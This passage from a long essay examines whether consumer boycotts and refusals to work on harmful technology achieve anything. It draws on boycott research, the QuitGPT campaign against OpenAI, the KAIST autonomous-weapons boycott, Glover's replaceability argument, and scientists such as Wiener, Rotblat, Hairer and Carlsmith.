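King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, defends using press reports on the grounds that a boycott without coverage has little chance of disrupting a company. That is a good reason to leave out unreported boycotts when studying what makes a boycott powerful. But it doesn't help someone who is thinking of starting one, because she can't know in advance whether her boycott will get coverage.

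Press reports can also make boycotts look weaker than they are. If a company gives in to a private boycott threat, the press has nothing to report. Some reports are also wrong. For *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts*, Garrett (1987) followed up 38 boycotts reported in the press. He couldn't trace the organisers of five, and both sides told him that another three had never happened.

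### Reputation matters more than sales

King found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of press coverage and when their reputation was already suffering. NewsOne reports that an earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. In the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King said that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, and that media attention predicts success better than the number of petition signatures. Some people who denounce a company keep buying from it out of habit, and others were never its customers, as in King's example of animal rights activists who boycott KFC.

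In the 2011 article, King measured how share prices responded to 133 boycotts, covering 177 cases of a boycott targeting a particular firm. He compared how each firm's shares moved on the day of the announcement and the day after with an estimate of how they would normally have moved with the market. On average, the shares did 0.46% worse than expected, which is a loss of $46 million for a company worth $10 billion. This figure reflects what investors feared over two days and doesn't measure how many customers left.

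The fall in share price depended more on the company than on the boycotters. By King's estimates, a company with ten times as many employees as another lost about 1.6 percentage points more. Companies with plenty of spare cash or a high place in *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms lost less. Street protests, celebrity support and the size of the group behind the boycott had no detectable effect on the share price, though they brought more coverage. Large organisations got more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as informal groups.

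News coverage of a boycott seems to hurt the target company only as articles accumulate. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that share prices fell by nearly 1% for each day of national coverage, but this simplifies King's result. He found that a new day of coverage typically came with a slight rise in the share price, and that each earlier article made the market's reaction 0.63 percentage points worse. Causation may also run partly the other way, because journalists have more reason to write about a boycott that is already hurting its target.

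Share prices may be a poor measure of what a boycott achieves, as the campaign against apartheid in South Africa shows. The economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) studied how markets reacted when legislators and shareholders pressed companies to leave the country, and when companies left. They found little visible effect on the value of companies and banks with South African business, or on South African financial markets. Their explanation is that most of these companies had very little at stake there.

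NewsOne nevertheless lists the boycott of South Africa among the successful ones, which is compatible with the economists' findings. They showed that the campaign had little effect through share prices, but they didn't measure whether isolation discouraged white South Africans from defending apartheid, or whether the campaign made it easier for foreign governments to impose sanctions.

Pressure can also take years to have an effect. Nike denied responsibility for its suppliers' factories for years before it began to inspect them, so a count of immediate concessions would miss it. McDonnell, King and Soule followed 300 large corporations and found that the ones activists targeted most often were the most likely to set up committees on social responsibility or publish reports about it. King argues that such reforms last because companies have to hire people who know the subject, including former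 activists, though a committee can exist only for show.

### What happens at the till

Researchers can use sales records to check whether customers leave during a boycott. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin American food company, praised President Trump at the White House, and many Latino leaders called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", in which people buy a product to support the company. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu studied 33,486 households that had bought Goya products in 2019 or 2020, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). Sales rose by 22% in the two weeks after the remarks. After three weeks the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

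Latino customers bought as much Goya as before, while sales in heavily Republican counties rose by 56%. Anyone following the news would have expected the opposite, since only 18 of the more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott. Tuchman points out that only 7% of American households bought Goya regularly, so few people had purchases to withhold, whereas anybody could join the buycott for the price of a tin of beans.

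This case involved one brand in an unusually partisan dispute, and the publicity may have worked as free advertising. Tuchman has also found that subscriptions to Spotify, the music streaming service, kept growing despite a boycott. Spotify is more like a chatbot than that brand is, though its subscriptions might have grown faster without the boycott.

Boycotts sometimes reduce sales. Americans boycotted French wine in 2003 because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?*, Phillip Leslie and Larry Chavis found that sales dropped 26% at the peak of the boycott and 13% on average over six months. Orley Ashenfelter and two colleagues disputed this kind of result, arguing that Americans buy a lot of French wine for the holidays and that sales drop every year afterwards. Whether or not the boycott reduced sales,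 the French government didn't change its position on the war, and any losses fell on winemakers, who don't decide foreign policy.

### QuitGPT

The best-known consumer boycott of an AI company began in January 2026. According to public records, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes how a loose group of activists responded by asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Attack of the Fanboy traces the idea to the marketing professor Scott Galloway, who had argued that the effects of losing subscribers could spread through the stock market and put pressure on Trump.

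QuitGPT soon also objected to OpenAI's work for federal agencies and then, at the start of March, to its agreement with the Pentagon. Euronews (2026) quotes a campaign statement that the military could now use OpenAI's technology for "killer robots and mass surveillance". QuitGPT recommended smaller services such as Confer and Lumo, as well as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but warned against Grok.

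The longer list of complaints gave more people a reason to join, but it also made the boycott harder for OpenAI to end. Someone who left because of Brockman's donations might not come back if the company rewrote its Pentagon contract.

The campaign's success is hard to judge because the figures measure different things. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported a claim of 700,000 pledges in June. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* looked at what happened to the app after the Pentagon deal. The organisers gave their own estimates to Psst.org in *Raving Against the Machine*.

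| Figure | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000, early in the campaign | TechRadar, from the organisers | People who said they had cancelled or would cancel |
| 2.5 million, early March | The Algorithmic Bridge, from the campaign | Signatures |
| 700,000, June | Everything-PR, from the campaign | Pledges to cancel |
| 4.5 million | *Raving Against the Machine*, from the organisers | People who joined on social media or through the petition |
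| 200,000 | *Raving Against the Machine*, from the organisers | Estimated cancellations |
| Up 295% | The Algorithmic Bridge | US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app after the Pentagon deal |
| Down 13% | The Algorithmic Bridge | Downloads of the app after the deal |

Only the last two rows describe what users did, as opposed to what they promised or what the organisers estimated. Uninstalls nearly quadrupled, but we can't turn that into a number of people without knowing how many delete the app on an ordinary day. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription. And many users may have left because of the news about the Pentagon, without having heard of QuitGPT.

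People who repeat these figures often blur the differences between them. Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott*, writes that more than 2.5 million people had chosen to delete ChatGPT and switch to another model, but 2.5 million was the number of signatures. The organisers say that uninstalls rose by almost 600%, about twice the increase that The Algorithmic Bridge gives.

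The organisers also say that their 200,000 cancellations reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year. The claimed drop is about 31 times that, so it looks like an estimate of what investors think those subscribers are worth. Psst.org had not verified the organisers' claims, and there seems to be no independent count of cancellations or lost revenue.

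Even if all 700,000 people kept their pledge, they would make up less than 0.1% of the roughly 900 million people who were using ChatGPT every week in February. The sociologist Dana Fisher, cited by Attack of the Fanboy, says a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, though a large enough one can.

If King is right about how boycotts work, QuitGPT's publicity may matter more than the money OpenAI loses. The organisers say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he had handled the Pentagon deal badly. That suggests the criticism embarrassed him, but admitting this would not commit him to changing the deal. OpenAI may have become more sensitive to bad publicity since then, because it was considering selling shares to the public when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described the campaign in June.

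QuitGPT's organisers have since started a campaign with a much narrower demand. *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and is partly financed by Brockman. Politicians can agree by signing a pledge, and voters can check the donation records afterwards.

### Five days in April

AI researchers won a much faster response in 2018. KAIST, a leading South Korean science and technology university, had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. Walsh had been asking KAIST about the centre since early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*.

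On 4 April Walsh and more than 50 other researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter. Its only demand was that KAIST's president give assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" (Fortune, 2018). Until they received those assurances, the signatories would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects.

The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons. Crowder (2018) notes that the boycott continued at first because Walsh thought the reply left some questions unanswered. According to TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends* (2018), the 56 signatories, from 30 countries, accepted KAIST's assurances on 9 April and called off the boycott.

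The researchers had several advantages over QuitGPT. Their demand fitted into one sentence, one man could meet it by making a statement, and everyone would know when he had. They were also withholding something KAIST valued. A university's standing depends on what other academics think of it, and some of the best-known people in the field were refusing to visit. Walsh had already tried a month of private letters without success, so the public announcement was probably decisive.

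It is less clear what KAIST gave up. The president said the university had never intended to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott changed nothing at the centre except to put a promise on record. If it was false, the signatories had only his word that the work would stop. They didn't ask KAIST to close the centre, break with Hanwha or allow inspections, so the university could meet their demand with a promise alone. The promise still had some value, because anyone who later caught KAIST building such a weapon could hold the university to it.

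### Practising what one preaches

Refusers can also influence people by example, without organising anything. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested something close to this in online surveys of Americans, published in 2016. Participants read about a climate researcher who advised people to save energy, and his own energy use differed between versions of the description. When his carbon footprint was large, participants found him less credible and were less inclined to follow his advice.

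In a second article, from 2019, Attari and her colleagues found that a speaker's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies they recommended. This is surprising, because whether a carbon tax would work doesn't depend on how often its supporter flies. The effect was much smaller if the speaker had since changed their habits.

These experiments measured what people said they would do after reading a short description. They also provide more evidence about the harm of hypocrisy than about the benefits of unusual virtue. A critic of AI who uses a chatbot every day may lose her audience, but that doesn't mean she would gain a bigger one by giving up spellcheckers too.

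A campaign for solar panels provides better evidence about behaviour. In 2018 Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues reported on 58 American towns where volunteers tried to persuade their neighbours to install panels through a local programme. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than those who hadn't. Keener volunteers may have been both more likely to buy panels and better at recruiting. But the researchers found the same pattern in three experiments in which they randomly varied what participants read about the volunteer. Participants took the installation as a sign that the volunteer really believed in solar panels.

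This supports Lawford-Smith's claim that a sacrifice makes a signal believable. But refusing AI is less visible than putting a solar panel on a roof. A colleague who writes her report without AI has to tell others that she did, and they may not like hearing it.

### Why abstainers annoy people

Julia Minson and Benoît Monin studied this annoyance by asking meat eaters about vegetarians. In the first of two studies, published in 2012, participants wrote down words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians, and 47% included something negative. The more a participant expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative the words were. In the second study, participants rated vegetarians lower if they were asked how vegetarians would judge them before giving their ratings rather than after.

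Because Minson and Monin varied the order of the questions, they could show that the thought of being judged causes at least some of meat eaters' hostility to vegetarians. The vegetarians didn't have to say anything for the meat eaters to imagine their criticism.

Monin had already found something similar with Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez in experiments about people who refuse a task on principle. In one of them, participants who did a task with racist implications and then learned that someone else had refused to do it disliked the refuser, while people who had only watched did not. The resentment also disappeared when participants had first written about a quality or value important to them, presumably because this made them feel less threatened.

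None of these experiments tested whether resentment makes a refuser less persuasive. A meat eater can find a vegetarian irritating and still believe that she is sincere, or even right. But together with Attari's results, the experiments suggest that someone who campaigns against AI faces an awkward choice. People may call her a hypocrite if she uses it, and those who use it may feel accused if she doesn't. She can probably make them feel less accused by explaining her reasons without suggesting that they are bad people. Admitting a few inconsistencies of her own, as Chan does about chocolate and cod, would also help.

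### A product with more than a billion users

Boycotts seem to work best when they attract lasting press coverage and the target cares about its reputation. It also helps if the target can grant the demand without giving up its main business, and if the boycotters have something to withhold. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 had this last advantage because most of the bus company's customers were Black. They stayed away for over a year, but it took a Supreme Court ruling to end segregation on the buses.

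People who refuse to use generative AI are in a weaker position as customers. More than a billion people use the technology, so ten million determined boycotters would be less than 1% of its users. Many of the people who object most strongly, such as Balaam, have no subscription to cancel, just as animal rights activists who don't eat at KFC have no custom to withdraw.

AI is also impossible to avoid completely, because it now runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, as KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out. The think tank AIER argues that a boycott's chances depend mainly on how much time, money or quality people lose by switching to the nearest substitute. QuitGPT's organisers seem to have understood this. Galloway's campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, credits them with the view that the most effective boycotts in history were "narrow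 and easy".

A boycott of one company has its own limits. In *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?* (Mello-Klein, 2023), the marketing scholar Yakov Bart says that boycotts succeed less often against companies with a lot of market power. King's finding about spare cash suggests the same about the biggest AI companies, which can draw on billions of dollars from investors. If users move to a rival that also copies books or takes military contracts, they punish one company without changing what the industry does.

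So a boycott has a reasonable chance of getting an AI company to drop a political donation or change a clause in a contract, if the press stays interested. Past boycotts offer much less hope for a demand like Marcus's, that companies stop releasing models until they are reliable. Companies that met this demand would lose most of their business, and none of the successes described here required a comparable loss.

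Persuading people by personal example also becomes harder as a technology spreads. When few people used chatbots, most of those who heard someone explain her refusal had no chatbot use of their own to defend. Now many of her listeners are users, and they may react as Minson and Monin's meat eaters did. She is likely to have more influence among people who know her well or haven't made up their minds, such as her students.

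Experts may have more power than customers. The 56 researchers who boycotted KAIST had influence because the university wanted their respect and cooperation, even though they could never have hurt its finances. The Association for Human Mathematics is in a similar position when its members refuse to advise AI companies or praise their results. A company that wants mathematicians to take its proofs seriously has a reason to care what a thousand of them think, unless it can find others who are just as good and willing to help.

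## Refusing work that someone else will do

An employer that loses one expert can often hire another. Someone who won't help build a technology therefore faces a harsher version of the inefficacy objection than someone who won't use it. Her replacement may have fewer scruples and do more harm in the job than she would have, in which case her refusal would make things worse. George the chemist heard this argument from his older colleague. Whether it should have persuaded him depends partly on replaceability, the degree to which someone else will do the work a refuser declines.

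### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to carry out such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. A hired killer or someone who runs a gas chamber could say the same, and few people would accept the excuse from them. But Glover defends consequentialism, so he can't dismiss the excuse just because it is shocking. He has to find a mistake in the scientist's account of the consequences.

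Glover deals first with people who admit to doing some harm but think it too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred people, which is as bad as eating a whole lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, calls this the principle of divisibility. The principle explains what the bandits did wrong, but it doesn't resolve the scientist's case, because someone else would do the work anyway. Similarly, if one bandit stayed at home and another hungry man took his place, the villagers would lose as many beans.

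Glover thinks that asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help either. Following David Lyons, he says the question has to include the relevant circumstances, so the question here is what would happen if every qualified biologist accepted weapons work whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it. Nothing would change. If we leave out what other people will do, following the test can lead to disaster, such as when a country gives up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

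Glover finds a better reply in the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could look for useful research instead, whereas a rival who lost the job to him probably wouldn't choose his next one for its usefulness. Accepting would also make weapons research slightly more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, while refusing on principle would slightly discredit it and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

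The job may also change him. If he plans to work as slowly as he can without being fired, he will have to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts he could confine the habit to the laboratory. He may also become disgusted with himself, which matters because people generally need some self-respect to behave morally.

A refusal can have larger effects through what Glover calls a spiral, in which the number of people doing something influences whether others do it. When people stop buying a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people stop. But nobody can predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. Glover also accepts that side effects sometimes aren't enough to justify refusing. An unknown scientist with a large family and hardly any hope of other work may do best by taking the job.

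Someone who still wants to refuse might appeal to the principle, which Glover takes from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a wrong may come into the world but not through me. She can still think weapons research is bad because of its results, and add only that she won't be the one to bring them about. Glover thinks she would be putting her own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar, and other sinners grab hold of her. When she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, it breaks.

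The story fits only some people who refuse work. The old woman pushes people back into the fire, but a scientist's refusal of a job harms others only if his replacement does more damage or his family goes short. Glover also objects that the principle treats doing harm as worse than deliberately allowing it, a distinction he doubts. He suspects that people accept the principle because they admire those who live by it, but we can admire a man who couldn't bring himself to shoot a prisoner and still think he should have done it.

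Glover admits that Solzhenitsyn's own defiance had incalculable effects in Russia and was clearly worth the risk. This is an awkward example for a consequentialist who has to decide beforehand, because someone who had calculated the likely results would probably have advised Solzhenitsyn to keep quiet.

### Subtracting the replacement

To estimate the harm she would add by taking a job, a person can start with the harm she would do in it, *h*, and subtract the harm her replacement would do, *r*. She should subtract all of *r* only if the employer is certain to fill the post without her. If her joining enlarges the workforce by a fraction *e* of a worker on average, the harm she adds is

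*h* − (1 − *e*)*r*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemist would do 100 units of harm a year at a weapons laboratory. If the laboratory would certainly hire someone else, she is fully replaceable and *e* is 0. If it has only a 6 in 10 chance of finding anyone, *e* is 0.4. If the post would stay empty, *e* is 1.

| Harm the replacement would do | Fully replaceable | Partly replaceable | Not replaceable |
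|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (less able) | 30 | 58 | 100 |
| 100 (equally able) | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 130 (keener) | −30 | 22 | 100 |

George's older colleague is describing the bottom left case, in which taking the job prevents 30 units of harm. But with these figures, George would increase the expected harm by joining if the laboratory had more than about a 23% chance of failing to find the keen rival or anyone like him.

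The calculation also leaves out what the rival does next. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticises the simple comparison between a person and her replacement, because each replacement leads to another. If George takes the job, the rival may go to a different weapons laboratory and displace somebody there. George would then have prevented much less than 30 units of harm, or none.

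Next, suppose the chemist hopes to improve the laboratory from within. She is fully replaceable by someone equally able, so her ordinary work adds no harm. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the job will change her, in which case she will work harder than she intended, recruit former students and do an extra 100 units of harm a year. If it doesn't change her, she has a 10% chance of persuading the laboratory to drop a project that does 300 units. Her expected effect is

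(0.2 × 100) − (0.8 × 0.1 × 300) = 20 − 24 = −4.

So she should expect to prevent 4 units of harm a year. But if the chance that the job will change her is 30%, she should expect to add 9 units. She should also subtract whatever her replacement would have achieved. If he would have had a 5% chance of stopping the same project, she adds 11 units of harm by joining, even on her original estimate. And if she could do more than 4 units of good in another job, she still has a reason to refuse this one.

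Whether to refuse a job can depend on how likely someone is to reform the employer and how likely they are to be changed by it. Both are very hard to estimate, and people who want the job are likely to exaggerate the first and overlook the second.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good through their careers, did much to popularise reasoning about replaceability. Its best-known example, quoted on the EA Forum, is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She seems to save 100 lives, but someone else would probably have done her job if she hadn't, so the difference she makes is smaller. By the same reasoning, a person in a harmful job adds less harm than they seem to. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, gave this argument as one of four reasons to consider earning a lot of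 money and giving it to charity.

A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre objected that such reasoning makes the harms of finance too easy to ignore. It quotes a Wall Street veteran who was asked how much the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to donate to undo the damage they caused. The answer was "More than they have ever made." That is a good reply to anyone who defends the industry as a whole, but it doesn't show how much harm one more trader adds, which is what an applicant needs to know.

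80,000 Hours soon became more cautious. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advised readers to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. It added that anyone who is a good fit for a job is probably not especially replaceable, and that they would need much more detailed analysis to claim confidently that they would have little impact.

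80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017, now advises against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem greater than the harms. Besides possible violations of rights, it warns of less obvious harm to a person's reputation, character and motivation, and says that taking such jobs makes them more acceptable to others. Even people who expect that someone else would replace them are given these warnings, several of which restate Glover's points about side effects.

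80,000 Hours still suggests that a job that would otherwise be wrong might be justified if its benefits are about 100 times larger than its harms, though people with different moral views might choose 10 or 1,000. In its example, a financier earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to effective charities, enough to save about seven lives. It estimates that this does over 50 times as much good as the job does harm. Since that falls short of 100, the financier should also ask whether the job exploits people or harms them without their consent.

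The article includes weapons development in a tentative list of jobs that are probably too harmful to take, even for someone who would donate generously from the salary. It recommends caution and outside advice for people who hope to change a harmful industry from within. For example, someone might reasonably work at a factory farm for a year to expose its conditions, especially if her job doesn't involve hurting the animals. George has no comparable plan. He would only do the same research a little more slowly than the other candidate.

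### Wiener refuses a paper

The mathematician Norbert Wiener helped the American military during the Second World War by building a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener (1947) published his refusal in *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, supplying scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent, and that such missiles could only be used "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately".

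He knew that his correspondent could get the paper from the government organisation that owned it, and suggested applying there. He accepted that he could "only protest *pro forma*", but was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue in public. Refusing lost him little beyond a colleague's goodwill. He gave up more by adding that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

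In *Pure Science*, an article in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use. He asked whether Wiener would have to suppress all his new results, since nobody could tell which ones the military might use one day. He also thought research had become too large and collective for individuals to matter much.

The objection about suppressing everything is weaker than it looks, because Wiener could withhold work with an obvious military use and publish the rest, though he might sometimes make mistakes. Fenwick's point about collective research is more serious. An existing paper is easy to copy, but few people could have done Wiener's future work, so withholding it might have delayed a weapon. However, the delay would have been short if large teams would have reached the same results a few months later. The letter could still influence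 other scientists, and Wiener published it so that they could make their own decisions.

### Rotblat leaves and Oppenheimer stays

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He was unhappy about the work from the start. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had long since given up on building a bomb, he decided that his presence "was no longer justified", as he puts it in *Joseph Rotblat*, and went back to England. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

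He suffered more than the loss of his job. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons, reports that the security services accused him of spying and that his belongings disappeared on the train journey. The authorities also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the United States dropped on two Japanese cities the following August. Because he had been ordered to keep quiet, his refusal could also hardly start one of Glover's spirals at Los Alamos. The good he did came later. Holdren recounts in *Retrospective* that he moved to medical research, and that in 1995 he and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their work against nuclear arms. His early exit probably made him a more credible campaigner, but it wasn't a requirement, since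 Hans Bethe stayed at Los Alamos until after the war and also became a respected advocate of arms control.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, tried to influence nuclear policy from the inside. *Scientists and War* (Crowley, 2004) describes how Oppenheimer was horrified that the bomb had killed Japanese civilians, yet went on to chair the main scientific committee advising the new Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered work on it to go ahead, and Oppenheimer eventually went along with the decision. The government suspended his security clearance in 1953.

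Few insiders could have been better qualified than Oppenheimer. He had the right expertise, enormous prestige and a formal role, and he still lost the argument that mattered most. If a junior chemist expects to reform a weapons laboratory, her chance of succeeding is probably well below 10%.

### The Star Wars pledge

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars. In 1985, scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois called the programme ill conceived and dangerous, and organised a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society.

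By 13 May 1986, 3,700 academic staff and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That September *Optics News*, quoted in OPN, reported that 57% of the professors in the top 20 physics departments had signed. Most of Princeton's physics and mathematics faculties had signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Scientists there said 75% of the physicists and 60% of the mathematicians believed SDI was "unworkable and dangerous".

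Signatories gave up research money when the military controlled most of the federal research budget. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* also reported that a Pentagon official told the Senate he was not interested in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims. Staff at government and industrial laboratories seldom chose who funded them, so for some of them the pledge would have meant promising to resign. Opponents at these laboratories wrote to Congress instead.

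The organisers thought that SDI and its political acceptance would "depend crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers". As a claim about labour, this was doubtful. Simon Worden of the SDI office told Physics Today that only a small percentage of technical people had signed and that very little of the research was the basic science that physics professors do. In a poll for the Union of Concerned Scientists, 549 physicists opposed deploying SDI systems by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research on them by 77% to 21%. Many opponents of deployment therefore supported the research. Campus work continued, and Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer who saw the programme mainly as a way to fund his work on semiconductor crystals.

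The organisers' argument about legitimacy was stronger. In their pledge, they argued that prestigious universities would lend their names to SDI by taking part, and so help it win support in Congress. A willing scientist elsewhere could grow the crystals or run the experiment, but he couldn't give the programme the approval of Princeton's physicists. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that members of the American Mathematical Society later voted on the same issue, and 57% of them supported a resolution refusing to give SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy".

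Congress did cut the administration's budget request for the programme, from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion for the 1987 financial year. Scribner, in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, attributes the growing reluctance in Congress to expert studies that cast doubt on the technology and to a dispute over the 1972 missile treaty. The pledge may have helped by showing that sceptics were not a fringe, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the studies.

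The pledge also had critics who shared its aim. Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues to turn down SDI funding. A scientist doesn't infringe anyone's academic freedom by refusing funding herself, but a department might if it punished people for not signing.

### Hairer joins an advisory group

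Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to work with AI companies. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL and Imperial College London, chose instead to join the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI prompted the group's creation after thousands of mathematicians endorsed the protest against the AI industry. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that the nine members take no money from AI companies and have not agreed to any limits on what they say in public, apart from keeping confidences.

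Hairer gives four reasons for joining. Mathematicians who refuse to tell companies how to publish results properly can hardly complain when the companies publish them badly. AI has already changed research, so ignoring the companies would be an "ostrich" approach. If mathematicians rejected OpenAI's first attempt to talk, the company could portray them as out-of-touch Luddites. And he had signed the protest calling on the companies to address the problems, so he would have felt like a hypocrite for turning down a chance to discuss them.

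Hairer's argument is about influence, and he doesn't claim that someone worse would take his seat. He acknowledges that companies can ignore the group's advice or use its existence for publicity. Jerome Buzzi, commenting on the post, doubted that the companies wanted advice, because they could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards. He thought that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

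OpenAI released its hundreds of manuscripts two weeks later. If the association is right that the company ignored the group's advice while using it to claim legitimacy, Hairer's fears soon came true. Like the SDI pledge, this dispute is mostly about approval, which companies can't get from a substitute. The association withholds its members' approval, while Hairer hopes to exchange some of his for influence. He can still resign and say why, and a company that wants respectable advisers has some reason to avoid that. But the threat loses its force if the group's members stay whatever the company does.

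### Carlsmith joins Anthropic

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had worked for nearly seven years, to help the AI company Anthropic decide what character and values its Claude models should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

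His reasons for joining are that he is especially well suited to this work and that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He adds that he might be right to work there even if the company did more harm than good, as long as his own contribution was good. But he is wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic accepting crippling commercial losses for safety.

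Carlsmith can't excuse his own job by saying that someone else would do it, because someone with rare skills adds more to a company than an ordinary applicant. His rare skills strengthen the case for taking the job if the work helps people, and the case against it if the work speeds up something terrible. He does apply the argument to the companies themselves. He thinks the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is that somebody else will build it anyway. He would prefer an enforceable agreement that nobody builds it until people understand how to do so safely. Without one, he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own, since some of its rivals would carry on.

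Carlsmith has also thought about how working at Anthropic might change him. He plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave, stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and publish freely on AI except when writing about his own work there. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was willing to accept shares in the company, since he would lose money if he found that a model was too dangerous to release. The worry is fair, and Carlsmith accepts that some risk remains.

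Some people think nobody should help build such systems. One of them commented that Carlsmith's essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he had overlooked the option of opposing the company. On this view, he could do more good by campaigning for a treaty to stop all the companies. The essay sets out other arguments for staying outside: companies will resist attempts to restrain them, and safety-minded employees may lead the public to trust the companies too much. Carlsmith answers that a pause would only buy time for safety research, which somebody still has to do, and that people inside a company can argue for restraint too.

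The two sides disagree about what is achievable. If governments might soon agree to stop, a persuasive critic is valuable, and each expert who joins a company makes its work look more acceptable. If they won't, companies will build the systems anyway, and it matters more who shapes them. Oppenheimer's experience should warn anyone who relies on persuading an institution to abandon its main project. But Carlsmith could still improve how Anthropic's models behave even if he fails to slow the company down.

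An acquaintance told Andy Matuschak, a designer who would not feel comfortable making AI more capable, that a reading tool built on existing models could do no harm because "you're just not that important". In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak (2023) agrees that his direct effect would be tiny, but points out that he could also influence others, because young designers and start-ups copy his work and their success attracts investors. Even if a well-known person is easy to replace in a job, their influence as an example may be much harder to replace.

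### How many others would also refuse?

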